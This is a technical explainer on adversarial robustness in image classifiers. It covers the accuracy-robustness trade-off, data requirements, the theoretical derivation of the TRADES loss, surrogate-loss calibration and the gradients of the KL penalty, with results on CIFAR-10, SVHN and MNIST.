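| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Both accuracies rose by several points with either method. Comparing networks trained on the same images gives the fairest measure of the remaining trade-off. Adversarial training lowered natural accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. These results are now mainly of historical interest because later methods train on many millions of generated images.

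Extra training images helped almost as much without labels as with them. Carmon and colleagues trained on 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images plus the unlabelled ones and exceeded the robust accuracy of training on all 50,000 labelled images alone. On SVHN, at a radius of 4/255, an extra 531,000 unlabelled images raised natural accuracy from 94.7% to 97.1% and robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%. Using the true labels of those images added less than half a percentage point to either. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, a 2019 paper, likewise reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones.

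The effect of robust training also depends on the type of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand small rotations and shifts, natural accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. These gains are consistent with the data account, because correct additional examples can help or harm depending on which solutions training tends to find, but the Bayes account gives no reason to expect them.

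### Networks that fit the training images robustly

Yang and colleagues compared the training and test accuracy of several methods on CIFAR-10. In TRADES, β is the weight on the robustness penalty. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, is a common way to help networks generalise.

| Training | Natural, training images | Natural, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
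|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES, β = 6, dropout | 96.60% | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

With TRADES, the generalisation gap is 14.47 points for natural accuracy and 42.65 points for robust accuracy. The ordinary network's natural gap is 6.19 points. The robust networks therefore have enough capacity to fit the training images, but much of what they learn doesn't generalise to new ones.

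The data account predicts these gaps, but the gaps don't rule out the Bayes account, since a large network can memorise a finite set of images robustly even when the classes overlap. The gains from extra images are stronger evidence for the data account, because the Bayes account by itself doesn't predict them.

Dropout reduced the robust gap for TRADES from 42.65 to 26.49 points. About three quarters of this reduction came from lower robust accuracy on the training images, and the rest came from a 3.74-point rise in robust test accuracy. Natural test accuracy rose by only 0.23 points. For adversarial training, dropout raised natural test accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% but slightly lowered robust test accuracy. Stopping training early also limits overfitting. Since neither technique adds images, part of the loss in accuracy must depend on how training uses the existing ones.

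### How much data would be enough?

In the worst case, robust classification needs an enormous amount of training data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives an example like Nakkiran's second one, in which the label is a function of random bits and also appears in a faint feature that an attacker can erase. Nakkiran's function takes too long to compute, while Prach and Lampert draw theirs at random from all possible functions, so knowing the label of one string of bits doesn't help predict the label of any other.

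With 22 bits there are about 4.2 million strings, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, any learner can only guess once the attacker has erased the faint feature, so its robust accuracy is below 51%. Each further bit doubles the number of examples needed. Yet a perfectly robust classifier exists, and ordinary training can reach perfect natural accuracy by using the faint feature. A learner that avoids this feature has a natural accuracy below 51% too, so in this example the shortage of data does produce a trade-off.

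CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this structure. Prach and Lampert ranked directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them and removed the strongest 512 of the 3,072. Only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network reached about 85% accuracy. When they added back the strongest 16 directions, an ordinary network reached 86%, while a network built for certified robustness reached only 35% robust accuracy. The strongest directions were enough for robust networks to fit the training images, but not to generalise well.

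Prach and Lampert also trained certified networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. They kept computation constant, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. The result applies to networks whose outputs can change only slowly as the input changes, and adversarially trained networks may improve at a different rate.

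Other recent work suggests that the training method also matters. Two papers measure data requirements by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proves that if the family contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows only in proportion to the VC dimension. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) extends this to families without one and shows that, in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

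Both methods train many robust classifiers on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. A single classifier may have a weak spot near almost every input, and an attacker needs to find only one. Classifiers trained on different examples tend to have different weak spots, so most of the votes are correct at any given point. Training one classifier to minimise robust error on the training set can fail for some simple families of classifiers, however many examples there are. But voting isn't practical yet, because Montasser also proved that for some families the number of classifiers required grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

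These results are consistent with those of Schmidt and colleagues. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of about $d$, so the worst-case bound on the number of examples is larger than the roughly $\sqrt{d}$ that robustness requires in the Gaussian model. Ordinary learning is much easier in that model than in the worst case. The new theorems also compare a learner with the most robust classifier in the family, so they don't show how much natural accuracy that classifier loses.

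The choice of images matters as well as their number. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) selected or generated extra images close to the decision boundary and mixed them with others further away. They obtained nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth as many extra images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in training data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. They attacked the models with random noise, masks and image corruptions rather than ℓ∞ gradient attacks, so these rates may not apply to the usual benchmarks.

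### Where more data does not help

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that extra training examples can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers, and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which they lower the natural accuracy of robust classifiers. According to Raghunathan and colleagues, the outcome in the second paper depends on the attacker's strength. With small perturbations, the gap first grows and then disappears as data increase, while perturbations large enough to change the correct answer leave a permanent gap.

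Hard examples can have a similar effect. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the useful signal in hard examples is weaker than ε. In this model, adding more hard examples to the training set raises natural accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them.

A trade-off can remain even with infinite data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified type of network and normally distributed classes, adversarial training reduces natural accuracy by a fixed amount except in a special case. The Bayes account, rather than a shortage of data, explains such losses.

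Limited data can explain why robust training fails to find good replacements for the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, but not why those features are so useful to ordinary networks.

The 4.6-point gap that remained on CIFAR-10 after 500,000 extra images could mean that the networks still had too few images, or that robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy.

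## How is the TRADES loss derived from the boundary error?

TRADES doesn't depend on which explanation of the trade-off is correct. Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error, and TRADES replaces both with quantities that gradient descent can reduce. Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about these replacements, then simplified the result into a training loss. The theorem doesn't cover all of the simplifications, and their released code departs further from the theorem.

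### Replacing a count with a smooth loss

The theorem covers two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The network computes a single score $f(x)$ and predicts its sign. A natural mistake is an input $X$ with label $Y$ for which $f(X)Y \le 0$. The number of such mistakes changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Other search methods don't solve the problem in general, because minimising it is NP-hard even without an attacker.

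Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss $\varphi(f(X)Y)$, which falls gradually as the score moves to the correct side. The hinge loss, $\varphi(\alpha) = \max(1-\alpha, 0)$, is a simple example. It is 0.6 for a score of 0.4 on the correct side, 1.4 for a score of 0.4 on the wrong side, and 0 for a correct score of 1 or more.

A surrogate is useful only if minimising it leads to the right predictions. Let η be the probability that the label at some input is +1. The average cost of a score α there is

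$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha)$$

$H(\eta)$ is the lowest average loss of any score, and $H^-(\eta)$ is the lowest average loss among scores that are zero or favour the less probable class. The loss function is classification-calibrated if $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ whenever η differs from 1/2, which means that a score that fails to favour the more probable class always has a higher average loss than the best score.

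At an input with η = 0.8, the average hinge loss for a score α between −1 and 1 is $1 - 0.6\alpha$. The best score is 1, with a loss of 0.4. Scores of zero or below give the wrong answer, and their lowest loss is 1. The wrong answer therefore has a loss at least 0.6 above the minimum. It also raises the natural error at this input from 20% to 80%, the same difference of 0.6.

### The ψ-transform

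The ψ-transform generalises this comparison. Let $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$, the increase in natural error at an input when a classifier picks the less probable class. Then $\psi(\theta)$ is the largest convex function that never exceeds the corresponding increase in the surrogate:

$$\psi(\theta) \le H^-\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right)$$

For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$. Let $R_\varphi(f)$ be the average surrogate loss and $R_\varphi^*$ its lowest possible value. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that

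$$\psi\big(R_{\text{nat}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}}\big) \le R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*$$

Each input where the classifier picks the less probable class adds $|2\eta - 1|$ to the excess natural error, and other inputs add nothing. Because ψ is convex and $\psi(0) = 0$, ψ of the average amount is at most the average of the ψ values. At each input where the classifier picks the less probable class, the surrogate loss exceeds its minimum by at least $\psi(|2\eta - 1|)$.

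The inequality limits natural error when the surrogate loss is small, but how strict the limit is depends on which surrogate is used. The last column below gives the largest possible excess natural error when the surrogate loss is 0.01 above its minimum.

| Loss | $\varphi(\alpha)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | Largest excess natural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(1-\alpha, 0)$ | $\theta$ | 1.0% |
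| Sigmoid | $1 - \tanh(\alpha)$ | $\theta$ | 1.0% |
| Exponential | $e^{-\alpha}$ | $1 - \sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 14.1% |
| Logistic | $\log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$ | $\tfrac12(1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta) + \tfrac12(1+\theta)\log_2(1+\theta)$ | 11.8% |

The logistic loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy, measured in bits (logarithms to base 2).

### The upper bound

Theorem 3.1 of Zhang and colleagues applies to any data distribution, any score function and any λ > 0. It assumes a calibrated loss that is never negative and has $\varphi(0) \ge 1$:

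$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \varphi\!\left(\frac{f(X)f(X')}{\lambda}\right)$$

The proof has two steps.

1. Write the robust error as natural error plus boundary error. By the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues, the excess natural error is at most $\psi^{-1}(R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*)$. This leaves the boundary error to bound.
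2. The boundary error is at most the probability that an attack can change the prediction, whether or not it was correct. A changed prediction means that $f(X)$ and $f(X')$ have opposite signs, so their product is zero or negative, and dividing it by λ doesn't alter that. There φ is at least 1, because all four losses in the table equal 1 at zero and rise as their input falls. The average of the largest φ is therefore at least the probability of a change.

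The penalty compares the network's scores on the clean and attacked inputs, so it doesn't involve the label. It is at least 1 for a changed prediction at any value of λ, but λ affects how closely the penalty matches a count of changed predictions. Suppose the clean score is 0.5 and the worst attack lowers it to 0.4. The prediction doesn't change, but the hinge penalty is 0.8 at λ = 1 and zero at λ = 0.1. If the attack lowers the score to −0.4 instead, the penalty is 1.2 at λ = 1 and 3 at λ = 0.1.

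In the striped example, where the labels alternate within the attacker's reach, the extremes of λ produce the two classifiers being compared. As λ grows, the penalty approaches the constant φ(0), so minimising the sum leads to the Bayes classifier. As λ approaches zero, the penalty vanishes for predictions that stay the same under attack and becomes large for those that change, so the solution approaches a classifier that always gives the same answer.

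The left side of the theorem compares robust error with the Bayes error, not with the lowest robust error any classifier can reach. In the striped example, the left side can't fall below 1/2. A classifier that minimises the right side therefore need not have the lowest robust error.

### In what sense is the bound tight?

The abstract of the paper by Zhang and colleagues describes the bound as the tightest possible one that holds uniformly over all distributions and predictors. The claim rests on Theorem 3.2, which requires in addition that φ approach zero for large positive scores. For any θ between 0 and 1 and any small ξ > 0, the theorem guarantees that some distribution, some score function and some λ exist with $R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} = \theta$ and

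$$R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^* \;\le\; \psi\big(\theta - \text{penalty}\big) + \xi$$

Theorem 3.1 gives the opposite inequality without ξ, so the two sides are nearly equal in these cases. The theorem doesn't imply that they are close for a given dataset and network.

The proof uses a distribution on two points. The positive label is more probable at both points, but the score function is negative everywhere. This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero, and a small enough λ makes the penalty almost zero too.

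An example with one input and the hinge loss illustrates the bound. Let η be 0.8 and the score be −0.01 everywhere. The classifier's error is 0.8, which is 0.6 above the Bayes error. Its average hinge loss is 1.006, which is 0.606 above the minimum, and the penalty is zero at λ = 0.0001. The bound is therefore 0.606, close to the true value of 0.6.

Theorem 3.2 shows that ψ can't be improved, but it doesn't show whether the penalty could be smaller, because all the error in its construction is natural error. The theorem would still hold with any smaller penalty that is also zero for a constant prediction. The bound can also be very loose. If the Bayes classifier in the striped example has scores of +1 and −1, its robust error is 1 and its hinge loss is 0, but the penalty is 2 at λ = 1 and 11 at λ = 0.1.

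### From the theorem to the algorithm

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to motivate the following objective for several classes, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $p(x)$ the network's softmax probabilities:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(p(X), Y\big) + \beta \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(p(X), p(X')\big)\Big], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Several changes separate this objective from the right side of Theorem 3.1.

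- Zhang and colleagues drop $\psi^{-1}$ to keep the implementation simple and rely on λ to reflect its effect approximately. For the hinge loss nothing is lost. For cross-entropy, $\psi^{-1}$ is steep near zero, as the table shows, and no constant weight reproduces that.
- They move λ from inside the loss to a weight outside it. Inside the loss, λ doesn't fix the balance between accuracy and robustness, since a network that multiplies all its scores by 10 changes the penalty exactly as if λ were 100 times smaller. As an outside weight, β does fix how much each unit of penalty counts. The penalty remains an upper bound on boundary error if β is at least 1, but not necessarily if it is smaller.
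- They extend two classes to many. A network with ten logits has no single score whose sign can change, so the cross-entropy between two probability distributions takes the place of $\varphi(f(X)f(X')/\lambda)$.
- They replace averages over the whole distribution with averages over training images, and the exact inner maximum with the result of a PGD search. A weak search underestimates the penalty.

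A simpler guarantee survives the first three changes. Measured in bits, the cross-entropy on a clean image is at least 1 whenever the network is wrong, because the correct class then has a probability of at most 1/2. The penalty is also at least 1 bit whenever an attack changes the prediction. With two classes, the clean prediction gives one class at least half the probability and the attacked prediction gives it at most half. The cross-entropy

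$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i$$

is then lowest when both distributions are 50–50, where it equals 1.

The same holds for any number of classes. Every class other than the new prediction has an attacked probability $q_i$ of at most 1/2, so its surprisal, $-\log_2 q_i$, is at least 1 bit. The new prediction may have a lower surprisal, but the clean distribution gives at least as much weight to the old prediction, and the two surprisals average at least 1 bit because the two attacked probabilities sum to at most 1. For β ≥ 1, the whole objective in bits is therefore an upper bound on robust error if the inner search finds the true maximum.

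This simpler bound loses the comparison with the Bayes error. If every label is 80% certain, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.72 bits, while the Bayes error is 20%. The adversarial training loss is also an upper bound on robust error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this bound may not be tight in complex problems, but they don't prove that the TRADES loss is tighter there.

### Cross-entropy in the paper, KL in the code

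The released code uses the KL divergence for the penalty instead of cross-entropy. The two are closely related:

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = \underbrace{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}_{\text{entropy of the clean prediction}} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy depends only on the clean image and the weights, which PGD doesn't change, so maximising either quantity gives the same attack. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, note that the code uses KL for this search. Torchattacks, a library of attack methods, also uses KL.

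When training adjusts the weights, however, the entropy changes, and the two penalties differ. The table compares them for two classes. The score is the difference between the two logits, and both penalties are in bits.

| Clean score | Attacked score | Prediction changes? | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | no | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | no | 1.00 | 0 |
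| 0.01 | −0.01 | yes | 1.00 | 0.00007 |
| 4 | −4 | yes | 5.69 | 5.56 |

An attack that changes the score from +0.01 to −0.01 succeeds, but the KL divergence between the predictions before and after it is almost zero, far below that for an attack that lowers the score from 4 to 0.5 and fails. Moving both scores closer to zero makes the KL divergence of a successful attack arbitrarily small, so no value of β can make the KL penalty an upper bound on boundary error for every network.

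On the page for the released code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues state that the penalty should use a calibrated loss, in contrast to adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that penalises the straight-line distance between clean and attacked logits. But the proof requires only that the penalty, calibrated or not, be at least 1 whenever the prediction changes. Neither KL nor the straight-line distance meets this requirement.

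The full loss is in a better position than the KL penalty alone, because a network with scores near zero also has a high cross-entropy on clean images. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability $p$ of at least 1/2, and an attack changes the prediction. The attack must have lowered that probability to 1/2 or less, so the KL divergence is at least $1 - h(p)$ bits, where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. The total loss on this image is at least

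$$-\log_2 p + \beta\,\big(1 - h(p)\big)$$

The minimum over $p$ is about 0.60 bits at β = 1 and 0.90 bits at β = 6. If $p$ is below 1/2, the clean cross-entropy alone exceeds 1 bit. The robust error with exact attacks is therefore at most about 1.7 times the average loss in bits at β = 1, and 1.12 times at β = 6. This argument holds for any number of classes and supports the released loss more directly than Theorem 3.1 does.

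Omitting the entropy also helps prevent overconfident predictions. Helland and VanHoudnos leave it out of their analysis because minimising it pushes the network towards confident predictions, which they consider redundant with the ordinary loss. When labels are uncertain, however, minimising the entropy makes the network more confident than the ordinary loss alone would. For example, if an input's label is positive 70% of the time and no attack affects the prediction there, the loss with the KL penalty is lowest when the network gives the positive class a probability of 70%. With the cross-entropy penalty at β = 6, the loss is lowest at about 99%.

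### A check on handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues checked how tight Theorem 3.1 is by training a small convolutional network to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST. They put λ inside the hinge loss and used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. An ordinary network had zero test error and zero loss, so they set both the Bayes error and the lowest surrogate loss to zero. They estimated both sides of the theorem's inequality with a 20-step PGD attack.

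| λ | Robust accuracy | Left side (robust error) | Right side minus left side | Right side (bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.43% | 0.0057 | 0.0067 | 0.0124 |
| 3 | 99.41% | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0118 |
| 4 | 99.37% | 0.0063 | 0.0068 | 0.0131 |
| 5 | 99.34% | 0.0066 | 0.0059 | 0.0125 |

The bound is about twice the error it is meant to approximate. Zhang and colleagues describe the differences as very small, which is true in absolute terms.

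A task with 99.4% robust accuracy is also a weak test. Nearly every image has a large score that no attack brings close to zero, so the hinge loss and the penalty are both zero or close to it, and almost any reasonable bound would be small. Testing on a dataset such as CIFAR-10, where attacks change many predictions, would show whether the penalty stays close to the boundary error when that error is large. The check also doesn't test the changes that turn the bound into the algorithm, since it uses neither cross-entropy nor KL, and ψ has no effect with the hinge loss.

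### Does a lower surrogate loss mean a lower robust error?

Minimising an upper bound on robust error may still lead to the wrong classifier. Consistency is a stronger property, which requires the robust error to approach its lowest value whenever a sequence of classifiers brings the surrogate loss down to its lowest value. Calibration is the same requirement applied to each input separately. Without an attacker or any restriction on the classifier, consistency and calibration are equivalent for the usual continuous losses, and the hinge and logistic losses have both.

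Inputs with uncertain labels make robust error harder to handle. Suppose the labels in some region are evenly split. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout the region has a robust error of 50% there. One whose score stays near zero and keeps changing sign within the attacker's reach has a robust error of 100%. Yet the average hinge loss is 1 for every score between −1 and 1, so minimising it doesn't favour the first classifier.

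*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) showed that this problem affects every convex loss when the classifiers are linear. If the weights have length 1, the absolute value of the score is the distance from the boundary, so an attack with an ℓ2 radius of ε succeeds whenever the score is within ε of zero. A calibrated loss must therefore give scores in that band a higher average loss than scores outside it. When both labels are equally likely at an input, the average loss for a score α is $\tfrac12\varphi(\alpha) + \tfrac12\varphi(-\alpha)$. If φ is convex, this function is convex and symmetric, so it reaches its minimum at zero, in the middle of the band.

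Some nonconvex losses avoid the problem. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ is calibrated for linear classifiers after any shift to the right. With a shift of 1, the average loss at an input whose two labels are equally likely is 0.73 for a score of zero and approaches 0.5 for large scores of either sign. In a simulated example, Bao and colleagues compared the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss with the best one under a shifted ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between two flat stretches. With the hinge loss, 10.4% of points were within 0.1 of the boundary, compared with 1.2% with the ramp loss.

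Bao and colleagues originally stated that calibration guarantees consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, found a counterexample, and Bao and colleagues withdrew the statement in a corrected version. The loss used in adversarial training is the largest value of φ over all permitted changes to the input. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that this loss isn't calibrated if φ is convex and non-increasing, even for networks with one hidden layer.

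Their result for linear classifiers is broader, since without assumptions about the data, no continuous loss of the form $\varphi(f(X)Y)$ is consistent, and neither is its worst-case version if $\varphi$ never increases. The proof labels points with a linear rule, then flips labels at carefully chosen, unequal rates. The original rule remains the most robust linear classifier, but minimising any continuous surrogate gives a different one. Ramp losses are consistent under further conditions, for example when the family of classifiers contains one that minimises the surrogate.

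Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, dropped the restriction to linear classifiers and allowed any score function. They again found that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent. They showed that, for a loss to be calibrated, zero must not be among the best scores at an input whose two classes are equally likely. This condition is also sufficient if the loss is decreasing and calibrated in the ordinary, non-adversarial sense. For such losses, they could prove only a weaker property than consistency.

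Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, then determined exactly which losses are consistent for every data distribution. The condition again concerns the evenly split input, where the lowest average loss must be below φ(0). Losses such as the shifted sigmoid are therefore consistent when the classifier can be any function, but they can fail when it must be linear. These characterisations didn't describe how quickly robust error falls as the surrogate approaches its minimum, according to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), which addresses that question.

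The evenly split input is also a useful test of the TRADES loss, which none of these theorems covers. In the theorem's hinge-loss version, scores near zero give an accuracy loss and a penalty of about 1 each, while a steady score of 1 gives an accuracy loss of 1 and a penalty below 1. That version therefore gives a steady answer the lower loss, as does the cross-entropy penalty when β is greater than 1. With KL, the total loss is lowest when the network gives both classes 50%, and it is almost as low for scores that change sign very close to zero. The KL loss is therefore not consistent, and minimising it can lead to a robust error of 100% on such data when 50% is possible.

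It is doubtful whether this matters much for photographs. The arguments against calibration, including that of Awasthi and colleagues, depend on inputs that are almost equally likely to have either label, and most CIFAR-10 labels are much more certain than that. This weakens Awasthi and colleagues' suggestion that the lack of a principled loss may help to explain why robust accuracy is so much lower than natural accuracy. Bao and colleagues also proved that convex losses can be calibrated for linear classifiers when every label is sufficiently certain, but no comparable result covers deep networks trained with TRADES.

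### Losses with stronger guarantees

Consistency describes what happens in the limit, with no restriction on the classifier. In *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) instead proved an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound, which applies to a particular family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, such as networks of one design. It limits the gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest in the family, based on the corresponding gap in surrogate loss. They proved the bound for adversarial versions of the comp-sum losses, which include cross-entropy, and derived from these versions a smooth loss that is easier to minimise.

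The bound also contains minimisability gaps. Each gap is the difference between the lowest average loss that one classifier in the family can reach and the average loss if the best classifier were chosen separately for each input. Minimising the surrogate also minimises robust error when the gaps are zero, but the bound alone doesn't guarantee this otherwise. The family must also be symmetric and able to give confident, steady predictions around each input.

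Mao and colleagues turned the smooth loss into a training method called ADV-COMP-SUM and reported that it significantly outperformed TRADES. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), a thesis that collects this line of work, includes the comparison on SVHN and other datasets. The result shows that a loss with a consistency guarantee can compete in practice, but it doesn't establish that the guarantee explains the improvement, since the two losses also penalise changes in the network's scores differently.

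## What does the KL term do to a network during training?

Training can reduce the KL penalty by making the attacked prediction more like the clean one, or the clean prediction more like the attacked one. TRADES does both at once, and changing the clean prediction can lower natural accuracy.

### The training algorithm

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues scaled the pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and used these steps for each batch of 128 images:

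1. Copy each clean image $x$ and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. This gives the starting point for the attacked image $x'$.
2. Run ten steps of PGD from this point, with a step size of 0.007 and a radius of 0.031. The search raises the KL divergence between the predictions on $x$ and $x'$ instead of the cross-entropy with the label.
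3. Average the following loss over the batch and update the weights once:

$$-\log p_y(x) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The search needs the random start because the two predictions are equal at the clean image, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero too. Without noise, the search would never leave the clean image. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the cross-entropy with the label usually has a non-zero gradient there. The noise can be tiny, about a quarter of a level on the 0–255 scale, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full 0.007 however small the gradient is. The search can reach the limit of 0.031 in five steps and use the remaining steps to change direction.

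Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network for 100 passes through the training set, with a learning rate of 0.1 and β set to 1 or 6. That comes to about 39,000 weight updates and 390,000 attack steps. They recommend a β between 1 and 10 on the page for their code.

During the search, the code switches the network's batch normalisation layers to rescaling its internal values with stored averages instead of the current batch's statistics. This choice, the type of random start and the penalty on large weights can together change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five percentage points.

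The search for adversarial images is essential. An earlier method, stability training, also penalised differences between two predictions, but it altered the images with random noise instead of an attack. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train a network on CIFAR-10, the network had 94.64% natural accuracy and 0.15% robust accuracy. Random noise rarely moves an image in the few directions that change the prediction most, so penalising its effects does little to protect against an attacker who looks for those directions.

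### One image with three classes

Suppose that the first of three classes is correct. The network's logits are (2, 0.5, −1) on the clean image and (1, 1.2, −0.5) on the attacked one. The softmax function turns them into these probabilities:

| | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, $p$ | 0.786 | 0.175 | 0.039 |
| Attacked image, $q$ | 0.409 | 0.500 | 0.091 |

The attack has changed the prediction from class 1 to class 2. The KL divergence is

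$$0.786 \log\frac{0.786}{0.409} + 0.175 \log\frac{0.175}{0.500} + 0.039 \log\frac{0.039}{0.091} \approx 0.296$$

The cross-entropy on the clean image is $-\log 0.786 \approx 0.241$. At β = 6, the total TRADES loss is 0.241 + 6 × 0.296 ≈ 2.02, and the KL term accounts for 88% of it. Adversarial training uses only the attacked image and its label, so its loss would be $-\log 0.409 \approx 0.894$.

The KL term is a divergence between softmax probabilities, although people often describe it as a divergence between logits. The KL formula doesn't apply to logits, because they can be negative and don't have to add up to 1. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, write the term with softmax probabilities, and Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe it as a divergence between output distributions.

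Adding 3 to all three attacked logits leaves $q$ unchanged, so the KL divergence stays at 0.296, but the straight-line distance between the two sets of logits rises from 1.32 to 5.47. The KL penalty is also small for most changes that leave the network confident. If the logits fall from (10, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 0), the distance between them is 5, but the KL divergence is only 0.013.

### The gradient on both predictions

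Let $z$ be the clean logits and $z'$ the attacked ones. The attacked logits affect the divergence only through $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, and $\log q_i$ equals $z'_i$ minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Its derivative gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j} = q_j - p_j$$

On the clean side, raising $z_j$ increases $p_j$ at a rate of $p_j(1-p_j)$ and lowers every other $p_i$ at a rate of $p_i p_j$. Substituting these rates into the KL formula gives

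$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = p_j\left(\log\frac{p_j}{q_j} - \mathrm{KL}\right)$$

For the example, the gradients are as follows. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive number means that the logit falls.

| Gradient | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, clean logits | −0.214 | +0.175 | +0.039 |
| KL, clean logits | +0.280 | −0.235 | −0.045 |
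| KL, attacked logits | −0.377 | +0.324 | +0.052 |
| Whole loss at β = 6, clean logits | +1.467 | −1.238 | −0.229 |
| Whole loss at β = 6, attacked logits | −2.259 | +1.946 | +0.313 |

On the clean image, cross-entropy raises the logit of the correct class and the KL term lowers it. The KL term is stronger for any β above about 0.77, so at β = 6 the loss pushes the network towards lower confidence in a correct prediction.

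This happens only if gradients flow through both predictions. They do in the published algorithm, because the weight update differentiates the whole loss without treating either prediction as a constant. The Torchattacks version of the attack treats the clean logits as constants, but it only searches for $x'$ and doesn't train the network.

The gradients in the table don't directly determine how the predictions change, because the same weights produce both sets of logits. If an update raises the logit of the correct class equally on both images, the loss falls, because the two gradients add up to −0.79, and the clean prediction becomes more confident. The loss mainly penalises the difference between the two predictions, and the network may be able to reduce that difference without becoming less confident on the clean image.

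### When a steady mistake has the lower loss

With two classes, let $s$ be the logit of the correct class minus that of the other, measured on the clean image, and let $t$ be the same score on the attacked image. If $p$ is the clean probability of the correct class, the gradient of the whole loss with respect to $s$ is

$$(1-p)\big(\beta p\,(s - t) - 1\big)$$

The loss pushes the clean score down whenever the attack reduces the image's score by more than $1/(\beta p)$. For an image with $p = 0.9$, this threshold is 1.11 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 6.

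When the network barely classifies an image correctly, the KL term can push it towards a mistake. Suppose the clean score is 0.2 and the attacked score is −2. At β = 6, the loss is 3.83. If both scores were −0.2, the network would be wrong with or without an attack, but the loss would be only 0.80. Even if both scores were −2, the loss would be only 2.13. At the original scores, the gradient of the loss is +2.82 for the clean score and −2.58 for the attacked one, so an update that moves both scores equally lowers the loss by moving them towards the wrong class.

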